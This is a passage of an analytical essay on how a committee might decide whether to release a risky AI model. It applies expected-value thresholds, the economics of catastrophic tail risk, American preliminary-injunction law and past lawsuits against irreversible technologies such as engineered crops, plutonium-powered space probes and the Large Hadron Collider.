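The worked example has a single bad outcome, with a loss of 1,000. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.05% chance of losing 100,000, and so on, each loss ten times larger and ten times less likely than the one before. Each possible loss adds 50 to the expected loss. With only the losses of 1,000 and 10,000, the expected loss is 100 and the expected benefit is 94.5, so the committee should refuse. If the series never ends, the expected loss is infinite.

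If each tenfold increase in the loss is instead a hundred times less likely, the steps add 50, then 5, then 0.5, for a total of about 56, and the release is still worth about 39. The decision depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows, and the committee has no data on that because the worst outcomes have never happened.

The economist Martin Weitzman proved the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). With limited data, the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets worse (a "fat tail"). Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing one more dollar grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, the expected gain from protecting the future is infinite, so society should give up almost everything it has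 today for a slight reduction in the risk.

William Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that the assumption about consumption implies that society would pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) argued that the harm from losing a dollar must have a limit. With such a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

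The critics are right that even the worst loss is finite, so a committee can avoid an infinite result by capping L. Weitzman accepted this but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. In the first series above, a cap of 1,000 makes the release worth 45, while a cap of 10,000 makes it a loss. A committee should therefore state its cap and show whether a different one would change the decision. If every plausible cap above 1,000 leads to refusal, the formula gives a clear answer.

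### Tiny probabilities of vast loss

The rule can look absurd even when the loss is finite, if the loss is very large and its probability very small. If someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of a trillion units, that adds 1,000 units to the expected loss, ten times the benefit of a safe release. Anyone could therefore block any release by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

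The committee can ask for a mechanism by which the model would cause the disaster, and for evidence that each step is possible. A story that applies equally to every model gives no reason to treat this one differently. The committee must also count remote benefits. A one-in-a-billion chance that the model helps prevent a disaster cancels out an equal chance that it causes one of the same size.

Ignoring every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, is simpler but fails when the same decision comes up many times. A thousand releases that each carried a one-in-a-million risk would together carry a risk of about one in a thousand, yet the committee would have ignored the risk each time. It could instead apply the cut-off to the whole series, but it would then have to guess how many releases there will be.

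Very small estimates also deserve suspicion because the argument behind them may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure. A committee should not rely on an estimate of one in a billion unless it is similarly confident in the reasoning behind the estimate.

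### Benefits and harms that fall on different people

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. A pancreatic cancer patient who tries an unproven drug could benefit from it and can agree to the risk, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model the attacker used, and nobody asked them to accept the risk.

Unequal shares also distort a developer's calculation. Suppose the developer collects 50 of the 100 in benefits from a safe release and would pay for only 50 of the 1,000 in damage from an unsafe one. Its threshold is then 50%, while society's is 9.1%. A model with a 30% chance of severe harm would be worth 20 to the developer and −230 to society. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally define the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

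Making the developer pay for the damage would bring the two thresholds closer together, but only up to the amount the company can pay before it goes bankrupt. Payment also can't compensate people who have died. A ceiling on the risk to any one group can protect people in advance, and American oil and gas facilities already face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The committee could apply such a ceiling first and use the cost-benefit rule only for releases that satisfy it. Some releases with a positive total value would then be rejected, and the people who would have benefited from them would lose those benefits so that others could be protected.

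## The preliminary injunction test

Judges face a similar choice when someone asks them to stop an act before trial. In June 1985 Hospital Products, one of the world's two main makers of reusable surgical staplers, told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor replied that its contract had renewed automatically, and sued. It might have lost its stapler customers for good before a trial could settle who was right. But if the judge made the supplier continue and the supplier later won, the supplier, already short of money, would have spent months working with a distributor it had the right to drop. About a month after the dispute began, the judge ordered the supplier to honour the contract until trial, and two months later the supplier filed for bankruptcy.

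The judge could not escape the problem by waiting for better evidence, because doing nothing would have let the supplier go ahead.

### The four factors

American federal courts take their test from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Someone who wants a preliminary injunction must establish that:

- they are likely to succeed on the merits, which means winning the case itself;
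- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides (the "balance of equities") favours them;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

The case concerned Navy exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the Navy's sonar injured whales and dolphins, and that the law required a full environmental study before the exercises began. The lower courts let the exercises continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them, including a requirement to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship.

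The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and required harm to be likely. The trial judge had already found harm nearly certain, so the stricter standard did not decide the case. The justices lifted both restrictions because they held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a proven injury to the animals.

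Neither side had strong evidence of the harm it predicted. The Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal, but the plaintiffs argued that some species dive too deep for anyone to notice their injuries. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that the Navy's own assessment predicted 564 physical injuries. No one knew how much the restrictions would harm training, either. The appeals court had called the Navy's fears speculative because the Navy had never trained under such rules. The Supreme Court replied that this is almost always true when a plaintiff wants to change a defendant's conduct, and it deferred to the judgment of senior officers.

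Judges have special reasons to defer to admirals about war, but a release committee has no such reason to defer to a developer about the losses a delay would cause. The committee should ask for evidence of those losses as well as of the danger.

The majority also thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". One could argue from this that courts should treat a new technology differently, though the remark is an aside and people can disagree about what is new. Ginsburg noted that the Navy was changing to a "surge" style of training, so the earlier 40 years of training were a weaker guide than they seemed. Similarly, a developer could describe Kimi K3.1 Pro as an existing model with extra training, even though that training more than doubled its score on Moonshot's hacking test.

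Ginsburg also objected that the Navy planned to finish its environmental study one month after the last exercise. A plaintiff who says nobody has studied a danger will struggle to prove that it is likely, so she thought such plaintiffs should be able to rely more on the strength of their legal case.

### Leubsdorf's example and Posner's formula

The law professor John Leubsdorf complained in 1978 that courts worded the test in many different ways without explaining why. He proposed that every version should have the same aim, to minimise the irreparable loss of legal rights that a hasty decision is likely to cause. In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, Mullenix (1987) reproduces Leubsdorf's main example to attack it.

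A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare payments. The money would let him buy food in bulk, so it is worth $32 a month to him. Judgment is five months away, so he has $160 at stake and the agency has $100. Neither could recover the money later, because the man could not afford to repay it and the law bars claims against the agency for past months. The judge gives him a 40% chance of winning. Refusing the injunction has an expected cost of 40% of $160, or $64. Granting it has an expected cost of 60% of $100, or $60. The judge should therefore grant it, even though the man will probably lose his case.

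Richard Posner, an appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, turned this reasoning into algebra when the stapler dispute reached his court. The Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986) tells a judge to grant a preliminary injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting. Judges can include the public interest by counting harm to outsiders in Hp or Hd.

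Moving the terms in P to one side gives

P > Hd / (Hp + Hd)

This has the same form as the decision threshold B/(B + L), with the harm from wrongly stopping the defendant in place of B and the harm from wrongly letting the defendant proceed in place of L. In Leubsdorf's example the threshold is 100/260, or about 38.5%, so the plaintiff's 40% chance of winning is just enough for an injunction.

Judge Luther Swygert, who heard the case with Posner, dissented. He thought a precise formula contradicted the flexibility injunctions are supposed to have. Mullenix added that the formula made little difference in practice. In one later case, the trial judge described the plaintiffs' likely harm as "moderate", found the defendant's about equal, called the plaintiffs' chance of winning "rather low" and refused the injunction. Mullenix concluded that the judge had followed a rough sense of the merits,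 as judges always had, and that the formula only made this look scientific.

Yet the judge's reasoning in that case was sound. When the two harms are equal, the formula sets the threshold at 50%, and a "rather low" chance is below that whatever the exact figures are.

The legal scholar Douglas Laycock raised a more serious difficulty, which Bray (2026) quotes with approval in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*. Even in theory, harm is a range of possible developments, each with its own probability, rather than a single number, and a judge can usually say only that a harm is severe or slight, or that a case is strong or weak. Posner had partly anticipated this, since he offered the formula as an aid to analysis rather than a "quantitative straitjacket". The formula is most useful when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other, and it can mislead in a close case. If the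 welfare claimant's chance of winning were 38% instead of 40%, the answer would change, but no judge can estimate a chance that precisely.

### The sliding scale after *Winter*

Posner's formula allows a weaker legal case when the plaintiff stands to lose more. If the plaintiff's and defendant's harms are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than 50% chance of winning. That threshold falls to 25% if the plaintiff's harm is three times the defendant's, and to 9.1% if it is ten times as large. Courts had long reasoned this way without a formula, and lawyers call the approach the sliding scale.

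*Winter* seems to rule out an injunction for a plaintiff with a 25% chance of success, because it requires that the plaintiff be "likely" to succeed. Ginsburg wrote that the Court had never rejected the sliding scale and that she did not believe it was doing so in *Winter*. Lower courts still disagree about whether it did.

The dispute came up again in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, wanted to block a Tennessee law that makes social media companies check users' ages and obtain parents' consent for minors. The trial judge read *Winter* as a list of requirements and denied the injunction because the companies had not shown sufficiently certain and imminent harm. On 28 August 2026 the appeals court told him to reconsider. Under the circuit's precedents, the four items are factors to weigh against one another, so a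 strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on another. The appeals judges acknowledged that the trial judge's reading of *Winter* might be correct, but said only the Supreme Court or the full appeals court could change the circuit's rule.

Even in that circuit, a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely and immediate. Under the scale, severe harm can therefore make up for doubts about the law, but not for a low probability that the harm will occur.

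The Sixth Circuit also accepted that a financial loss can be irreparable if companies spend money obeying a law that turns out to be invalid and cannot recover it even if they win the case. An AI developer could make the same argument about an unlawful ban on a release, so both sides of such a case may claim irreparable harm.

Public authorities usually have to pass the same test. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, can ask courts for injunctions against employers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds That Traditional, Four-Part Preliminary Injunction Standard Applies* (2024), some courts had given the board an easier, two-factor test. The Supreme Court ended this in *Starbucks v. McKinney* by a vote of 8 to 1. Its reason, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Lower Standard For Preliminary Injunctions* (2024), was that nothing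 in the labour statute overcame the presumption in favour of the four traditional criteria. Legislators who want judges to stop AI releases on weaker evidence would therefore have to write that into the law.

### Serious harm that is not likely

The worked example, with a benefit (B) of 100 and a loss (L) of 1,000, had a threshold of 9.1%. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of being unsafe instead of 5%. Releasing it then has an expected loss of 120, and blocking it has an expected loss of 88, so blocking is the better choice under the formula. A rule that blocks a release only when harm is likely would allow this one, because a 12% chance is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word.

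The Supreme Court did not put a number on "likely" in *Winter*. If the word means more than 50%, the two rules give different answers for every probability between 9.1% and 50%. At 40%, the release has an expected value of 60 − 400 = −340, but the likelihood rule would still allow it.

Courts apply the stricter rule, which requires that harm be likely, partly because an injunction forces someone to act, or to stop acting, before anyone has proved that they did wrong. The rule also keeps out most speculation. Plaintiffs can easily describe terrible possibilities, and a judge with a few weeks and an incomplete record may be unable to tell a sound estimate of 12% from a guess.

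Unfortunately, the requirement that harm be likely also excludes small probabilities that rest on good evidence. Suppose that careful tests show a 12% chance that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, while a rumour suggests a 60% chance that the model would crash a stock exchange. A judge who looks only at the probabilities would take the rumour more seriously. A release committee has time to examine the tests, so it can require good evidence for an estimate without requiring a high estimate.

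A plaintiff might try to avoid the problem by describing the harm as a loss of control over the model's weights. The chance of a disaster may be 12%, but it is certain that nobody can recall the weights once a developer publishes them. Courts sometimes treat a loss of control as an injury in itself. For example, a judge can stop a former employee from publishing a trade secret because no later order could make the information secret again. The comparison is imperfect because the owner of a trade secret loses something valuable as soon as it becomes public, whereas publishing weights need not hurt anyone. A judge would still have to ask how likely someone was to use the weights to cause harm.

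### Orders that hold things in place

Whether a judge should act on a 12% chance also depends on what a preliminary injunction is for. In *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, the law professor Samuel Bray (2025) describes it as a "hold in place" order. It stops the parties from acting before trial in ways that would prevent the court from giving an effective remedy afterwards. Bray thinks federal courts increasingly use it instead as an early verdict on who is right.

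In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that preliminary injunctions "do not conclusively resolve legal disputes". The case was about lawyers' fees, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Today's Argument in Lackey v. Stinnie* explains. Because of this holding, plaintiffs who had won only a preliminary injunction before their case became moot could not claim their fees.

In the 2026 article, Bray asks what the law would look like if judges could start afresh. To protect its options, a court would compare the irreparable harm from acting with the irreparable harm from not acting, and consider what it might learn as the case went on. For example, the owner of a disputed Vermeer may be about to send it abroad, or someone may be about to tear down a disputed house. The strength of the legal case would matter because it affects how likely the court is to need the remedy. As a separate requirement,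 the plaintiff would have to show only that the case raised a serious question.

Bray treats the harm from not acting as an expected value, so a harm's size can make up for its low probability. On that view, a 12% chance of losing 1,000 could justify an order. But Bray warns judges against trying to prevent every possible harm during a lawsuit, and the outcome without an injunction may be good enough.

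Bray argues for relying less on the merits partly because judges predict them badly at an early stage, and he quotes a judge who made this point in a logging case. Both sides agreed that loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres without an injunction, so the immediate effect was easy to predict, while the legal arguments were still undeveloped. But with an AI release, a statute might plainly require a safety test that the developer skipped, while nobody could say with confidence whether the model would cause a disaster. A judge would then have more reason to trust the prediction about the law than the prediction about the harm.

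Bray also criticises orders that run "on autopilot" until judgment. Judges could instead limit each order to a fixed period and ask both sides to suggest milestones that would justify ending or extending it. Judges find it harder to change course once they have publicly predicted who will win, and a fixed review date makes them more likely to reconsider. Brooks (2023) likewise argues that the chance to reconsider distinguishes these hearings from others, and that courts should choose the order that makes the best use of it.

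### What a release committee can borrow

A committee can copy the comparison between the two errors, but it needs to replace the first factor, success on the merits. That factor concerns a legal right, and whether a release is lawful doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

A court deciding whether to stop the release in the worked example would need two probabilities, the 12% chance that the model is unsafe and the chance P that the plaintiff would win at trial. Suppose all the losses would be irreparable. The expected harm from releasing the model is 120 and the expected benefit lost by blocking it is 88. Under Posner's formula, the judge should grant the injunction if P × 120 is greater than (1 − P) × 88, which is true when P is above about 42%. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning would fail, since 36 is less than 61.6, even though a committee with the same evidence should withhold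 the model. If no law restricts dangerous releases, P is zero and the plaintiff loses however great the danger is.

The committee does not have to ask whether anyone has a right to stop the release, so it should replace P in the formula with the probability of severe harm, and Hp with L. It must not also reduce L for the chance that the harm never happens. That would count the 12% twice and shrink the expected loss from 120 to 14.4, and the committee would approve a model it ought to refuse.

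Judges also hear both sides before they grant a preliminary injunction. In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side, but the federal rule in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs* requires sworn facts clearly showing that immediate, irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. According to Bray, such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. A developer's own committee may hear only from people who want to release the model. It could appoint someone to argue against release, with access to the same test results. It would still have to consider people whom neither advocate represents, because Bray observes that judges tend to overlook people who are not parties to the case.

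A preliminary injunction ends when the court gives judgment, if not before. No trial follows a committee's decision, so a hold "until we know more" could last for years. The committee can make a hold temporary by setting an end date and stating what evidence would lift it sooner, but it cannot make a release of weights temporary in the same way.

Federal rules also require a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order proves mistaken. Bray notes that judges often ignore this requirement. Few campaign groups could afford a bond large enough to cover a major developer's lost revenue, so strict enforcement would keep most of them out of court.

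Sometimes the defendant posts a bond instead, to cover the harm the plaintiff may suffer without an injunction. Suppose the developer in the worked example sets aside enough to pay for 500 of the 1,000 in damage. A court that counts only irreparable harm would reduce L to 500. The threshold would rise to 100/600, or 16.7%, and the 12% risk would become acceptable.

A committee concerned with society as a whole should not make that reduction. Compensation moves a loss from the victim to the developer, but a wrecked factory is still a loss to society. The bond makes the outcome fairer to the victims and gives the developer a reason to be careful, which may lower the 12% risk. If the risk stays at 12%, the release still has an expected value of 88 − 120 = −32.

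## Lawsuits to stop irreversible technology releases

Since the 1980s, campaigners have asked American judges to block engineered bacteria, a genetically modified crop, spacecraft carrying plutonium and a particle collider because they feared permanent damage. Most of these plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Under NEPA, an agency that has properly studied a danger may go ahead even if the danger is real, so the judges spent more time on the quality of the agency's study than on the danger.

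### Engineered bacteria and alfalfa

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed University of California scientists to spray potato plants with altered bacteria. The natural strain helps ice form on leaves. The scientists had removed the gene responsible and hoped the altered strain would crowd out the natural one and protect crops from frost. The spraying would have been the first authorised outdoor release of an engineered microbe. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, sued because it feared the bacteria would spread beyond the field.

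A trial judge stopped the experiment in 1984 and barred the NIH from approving others like it. In February 1985 an appeals court upheld the order against the experiment but lifted the broader ban. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the court held that the NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to prepare a full environmental impact statement. The court did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, but the NIH had dealt with the risk of their spread in a brief remark that few would travel and that those few would struggle to survive.

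A company then obtained a permit from a different agency to test similar bacteria on strawberries, and a court upheld that permit in March 1986, as ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records. Later that month the agency suspended the permit because the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The outdoor tests took place in April 1987, with no reported harm.

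The alfalfa case reached the Supreme Court. In 2005 the Agriculture Department's plant health service lifted all restrictions on Roundup Ready alfalfa, which survives a common weedkiller. Bees carry alfalfa pollen between fields, and growers of ordinary alfalfa feared that the engineered gene would permanently enter their crops. A trial judge held that the agency had broken NEPA by approving the crop without a full study. He cancelled the approval, banned almost all new planting, and forbade the agency to allow even limited planting until it finished the study. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2010), the government did not appeal the finding that it had broken the law, so the Supreme Court considered only the remedy.

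The Court overturned both bans in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), with one dissent. The ban on planting was unnecessary because cancelling the approval had already made planting illegal. JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010) quotes the principle that an injunction is a "drastic and extraordinary remedy", which a court should not grant when a milder remedy is enough. The ban on partial approval was premature because the agency might have allowed planting only far enough from the plaintiffs' fields to make the risk to them negligible, and the plaintiffs could have sued again if the actual terms endangered them.

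In his dissent in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, Justice John Paul Stevens (2010) thought the trial judge had good reason to distrust partial approval. He pointed to findings that the crop had contaminated other plants even in controlled settings, and that the agency had limited means of monitoring growers. Both opinions depend on whether anyone can enforce the limits of a partial approval. An AI developer can enforce the limits of a hosted trial by closing accounts. If it publishes the weights "for research only", it has limited means of monitoring whether users comply, as Stevens said of the agency and growers.

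The agency finished its study and approved the crop without restrictions in January 2011. In 2015 government scientists reported finding the engineered gene in alfalfa growing wild in three western states. The spread that the growers predicted had happened, and nobody is likely to reverse it. It is less clear that the harm is severe, since it falls mainly on growers whose customers refuse engineered crops.

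### Plutonium on spacecraft

The space probe *Galileo*, bound for Jupiter, carried about 49 pounds of plutonium to generate electricity. Three groups sued in September 1989 to prevent its launch on a space shuttle. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reports their claim that an accident could spread plutonium over a heavily populated part of Florida. The journalist Karl Grossman, an opponent of the mission, noted in *Kiss Florida Goodbye?* (1989) that NASA had revised its estimate of the chance of a major shuttle accident to 1 in 78. NASA also planned to swing the probe past Earth twice to gain speed, and put the chance of an accidental re-entry at less than one in two million. These figures cover different stages of the mission, and neither is the probability of a plutonium release, which also depended on whether the containers survived.

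On 10 October 1989, Judge Oliver Gasch refused to stop the launch of *Galileo*, and the shuttle released the spacecraft on 18 October, according to AmericaSpace's *Happiness Is…* (2023). A year later, the same campaign groups tried to stop the launch of *Ulysses*, a probe to study the sun, and Gasch heard that case too. He ruled that the groups had failed to show the launch could contaminate much of the East Coast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Clears Discovery for Takeoff Today* (1990). The government said the delay the groups wanted, of at least a year, would cost $350 million.

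Those numbers allow a rough version of the calculation a release committee would make. If the chance of a major accident was 1 in 78 and the containers would have failed in one such accident in ten, the chance of a plutonium release was 1 in 780. Even assuming that a delay would have removed the danger, spending $350 million on it would have been worthwhile only if the plutonium did more than $273 billion of damage. A delay would have had a purpose if, as the critics said, a solar-powered craft on an unmanned rocket could have done the job. Launching the same probe on the same shuttle a year later would have cost $350 million and left the risk unchanged.

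Opponents of *Cassini*, a mission to Saturn carrying 72 pounds of plutonium, sued on 7 October 1997, six days before the planned launch. Judge David Ezra of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii refused an injunction in *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997). He blamed the plaintiffs for the rush, since NASA had made its final decision in mid-August. He also held that a court may not second-guess an agency's expertise and may ask only whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. NASA had published two impact statements and had explained that solar power wouldn't work because sunlight at Saturn is only about 1% as strong as on Earth. The judge called the plaintiffs' criticism of NASA's risk analysis "essentially conjecture".

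They also argued that NASA's risk figures for *Cassini* might be as unreliable as its earlier ones, which had grossly underestimated the risk of an accident like the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Ezra objected that evidence about earlier missions showed little about how NASA had decided on this one. That was a fair answer under NEPA, but the argument deserved more attention, because the accuracy of NASA's earlier estimates matters to anyone trying to estimate the danger.

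Critics can also file late because they lacked information earlier. During the *Galileo* dispute, a review panel kept its three-volume safety report from the public. Robert Rich, a 19-year-old congressional intern, persuaded officials to let him read it and take notes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beverly Hills Youth Plays Key Role in Launch Battle*, he swore that one of them had told him the report would stay secret until launch approval so that the public and media could not influence the decision. The official denied this. Outsiders who want to challenge an AI release have a similar problem. For example, the government's test results for Kimi K3 came out only four days before the model's weights.

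### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the French-Swiss border that physicists use to smash particles together at very high energies. They alleged that the collisions might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or one of two kinds of exotic particle that would set off an equally fatal chain reaction. The American agencies they sued relied on a safety review in which CERN, the European laboratory that built the collider, found no basis for concern.

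Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* in September 2008 without deciding who was right. NEPA covers only "major Federal actions", and she found that the U.S. role in the Large Hadron Collider was too small to qualify. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat at CERN. She acknowledged that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

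The collider had been running for months when the appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case could not go ahead. It ruled on a different ground, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In the ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the court found that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury, that the American government did not control the collider, and that CERN was not a party to the case.

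The alfalfa growers had standing because the threat to their crops was particular and imminent, and because they would have to pay for tests to find out whether the gene had reached them. They got a hearing over a modest but probable loss. Sancho and Wagner, who alleged that the Earth would be destroyed, did not get one because they had to show a credible threat before any court would examine the evidence for it.

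### *Concord v. Anthropic*

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train its Claude models. They asked for a preliminary injunction to keep their lyrics out of the training of future models. Judge Eumi Lee refused it in March 2025, partly because the publishers could not define what they wanted her to forbid.

The publishers had listed 500 songs in their complaint, but they wanted the order to cover everything they owned or controlled. That could mean hundreds of thousands of works in a growing catalogue, so Anthropic would not have known which texts to avoid. The judge also found no irreparable harm. The publishers said that unlicensed training damaged the market for licences, but a court can award lost licence fees as damages after trial. The judge did not decide whether the copying was lawful.

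The ruling on harm has little bearing on a model that might help someone make a pathogen, since money cannot compensate the dead. The ruling on vagueness is more relevant. An order not to release "a dangerous model" would be vague in the same way as an order about an unlisted catalogue, because the developer would have to guess what it meant. A developer can easily follow an order not to publish the weights of a named model before a named date, and a judge can easily tell whether it has done so.

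### Rulings that did not measure the danger

The plaintiffs did best where an agency had skipped its study or done it inadequately, and badly where the study was thorough or the agency had too little control over the project. This pattern concerns procedure, so these few cases, picked because they are well known, are not evidence that judges consider irreversible technologies safe or would approve a comparable AI release. A private developer's decision to publish weights is not normally an act of a federal agency, so an opponent could not make the NEPA argument that succeeded against the NIH.

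Judges can act to prevent an unlikely disaster when the law allows it. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), a railway sued to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused because the mining company would lose a great deal and a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The court understood how removing the pillars could cause a landslide, knew that people had no protection from one, and did not require a probability above 50%. Its phrase should not be read literally, because trains also put lives at some risk and would have had to stop too.

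Later events do not show which rulings were right either. *Galileo*, *Ulysses* and *Cassini* all launched safely. But if the chance of a major shuttle accident was 1 in 78, 77 out of 78 launches would be expected to succeed, so one safe launch is almost no evidence that the estimate was too high. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the figure Grossman cited. The harmless frost tests of 1987 do not prove the 1984 injunction wrong, because the judges had to decide based on what the NIH knew at the time.

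### Johnson's proposal for judging experts

Law professor Eric Johnson wanted courts to be able to address the question that the collider judges avoided. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he imagines a judge who has jurisdiction over CERN and must rule on a preliminary injunction. Under a version of the test that some courts then used, the plaintiffs must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor. The loss of the planet would outweigh any delay to physics research, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious, and the judge doesn't understand the physics well enough to tell.

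Judges' usual methods for telling good experts from bad ones do not help much in these cases. One is to ask whether a theory can be tested, but the only test that could confirm the critics' theory would cause the disaster they predict, which would destroy the court too. Another is to ask whether other scientists accept the theory, but the lawsuit challenges those scientists' judgment.

Cost-benefit analysis was no more reliable, because its result depended on guesses. Richard Posner, whose injunction formula appears above, had studied an older American collider. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a one-in-a-million chance of it over ten years. The resulting expected loss of $500 million lowered the project's value from $400 million to minus $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, raising the yearly research benefit from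 $250 million to $350 million and cutting the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which raised the project's value to about $1.1 billion.

His alternative is to study the experts instead of the physics. A judge can't check the equations, but judges regularly assess whether people had reason to be wrong, careless or biased. He proposes that they ask four things:

- whether the theory behind the assurance is new or still changing;
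- whether the work may contain errors of calculation, data or modelling;
- whether group pressure or wishful thinking may have led honest people astray;
- whether the experts stand to gain from a reassuring answer.

The collider did poorly on all four. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. By 2001 others had shown that the collider might, if space had extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate, but a leading theorist questioned that in 2004. The 2008 safety argument relied on observations of eight white dwarf stars, five of which came from a single paper.

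The experts' calculations and judgment had also failed before. The safety review for the older American collider put one upper limit on the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. After the physicist Adrian Kent objected, a revised version lowered the figure tenfold and withdrew the opinion on what risk was acceptable. Incentives were another concern, because every author of the two main papers on the black-hole risk had ties to CERN. Johnson says a drug company that relied on such a review would face a scandal. A CERN physicist had also publicly called the critics "nuts", which could discourage younger colleagues from voicing doubts.

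Johnson thought the odds of the collider causing a disaster were very slim, but he wanted a judge with the power to compel documents and testimony to decide whether they were slim enough.

### Objections to judging the experts

Johnson recognizes that a determined opponent could use his method to stop any experiment that a judge found hard to follow, by arguing that scientists have been wrong about many things. He answers that the doubt must be specific. A theory that has survived decades of criticism deserves more trust than one from last year, and a judge can find out which kind of theory an assurance of safety depends on.

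A harder problem is that discrediting a reassurance does not show how large the danger is. Suppose a judge thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million, reads a safety paper that would lower it to one in a billion, and then learns that the paper's authors were biased. The judge should return to one in a million, and has no reason to go higher unless the bias suggests that the authors were hiding something. With the six billion people Johnson counts, a one-in-a-million chance still means 6,000 expected deaths, so discrediting the paper may well matter. But Johnson's four questions do not supply the judge's starting estimate. They are more useful when tests have already shown that an AI model has a dangerous ability, because the committee then has independent grounds for concern and needs to know how far to trust the developer's claim that its safeguards will hold.

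Some of Johnson's evidence can also be read in CERN's favour. CERN replaced its safety argument each time new theory undermined the old one, as a careful laboratory should. An organisation that never revised its case would look more reliable under Johnson's first question but might deserve less trust. Almost everyone who understood the physics worked in the field, so a judge who discounted all of them for bias would have had few competent witnesses.

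Litigation could also make the process worse, because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if lawyers can obtain every internal message that expresses one. A release committee can avoid creating that incentive by asking the same four questions in private and protecting the people who answer them. It can also look for cases where managers overrode a warning, as happened when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update even though some testers thought it felt wrong.

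Kent suggested deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and having experts with no stake in the experiment assess its risks well before it begins. The physicist Francesco Calogero wanted two teams, one to assess the danger as objectively as possible and one to try to prove that the experiment was unsafe. Either reform would have cost little before CERN built the collider. By the time Sancho and Wagner sued, the collider had cost more than $5 billion, and thousands of physicists had planned their careers around it.

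## The burden of proof

Kent's and Calogero's reforms might have produced a better assessment of the collider's danger, but they would not have settled what to do if that assessment was inconclusive. Decision-makers need a burden of proof to settle that.

### One model under two rules

"Burden of proof" covers several rules that a release committee can set separately. One rule decides which side must produce evidence, and that side loses automatically if it brings none. Another decides which side must persuade the committee, and that side loses if the committee is still unconvinced after hearing everything. The standard of proof sets how convinced the committee must be, and the default sets what happens to the model while evidence is missing.

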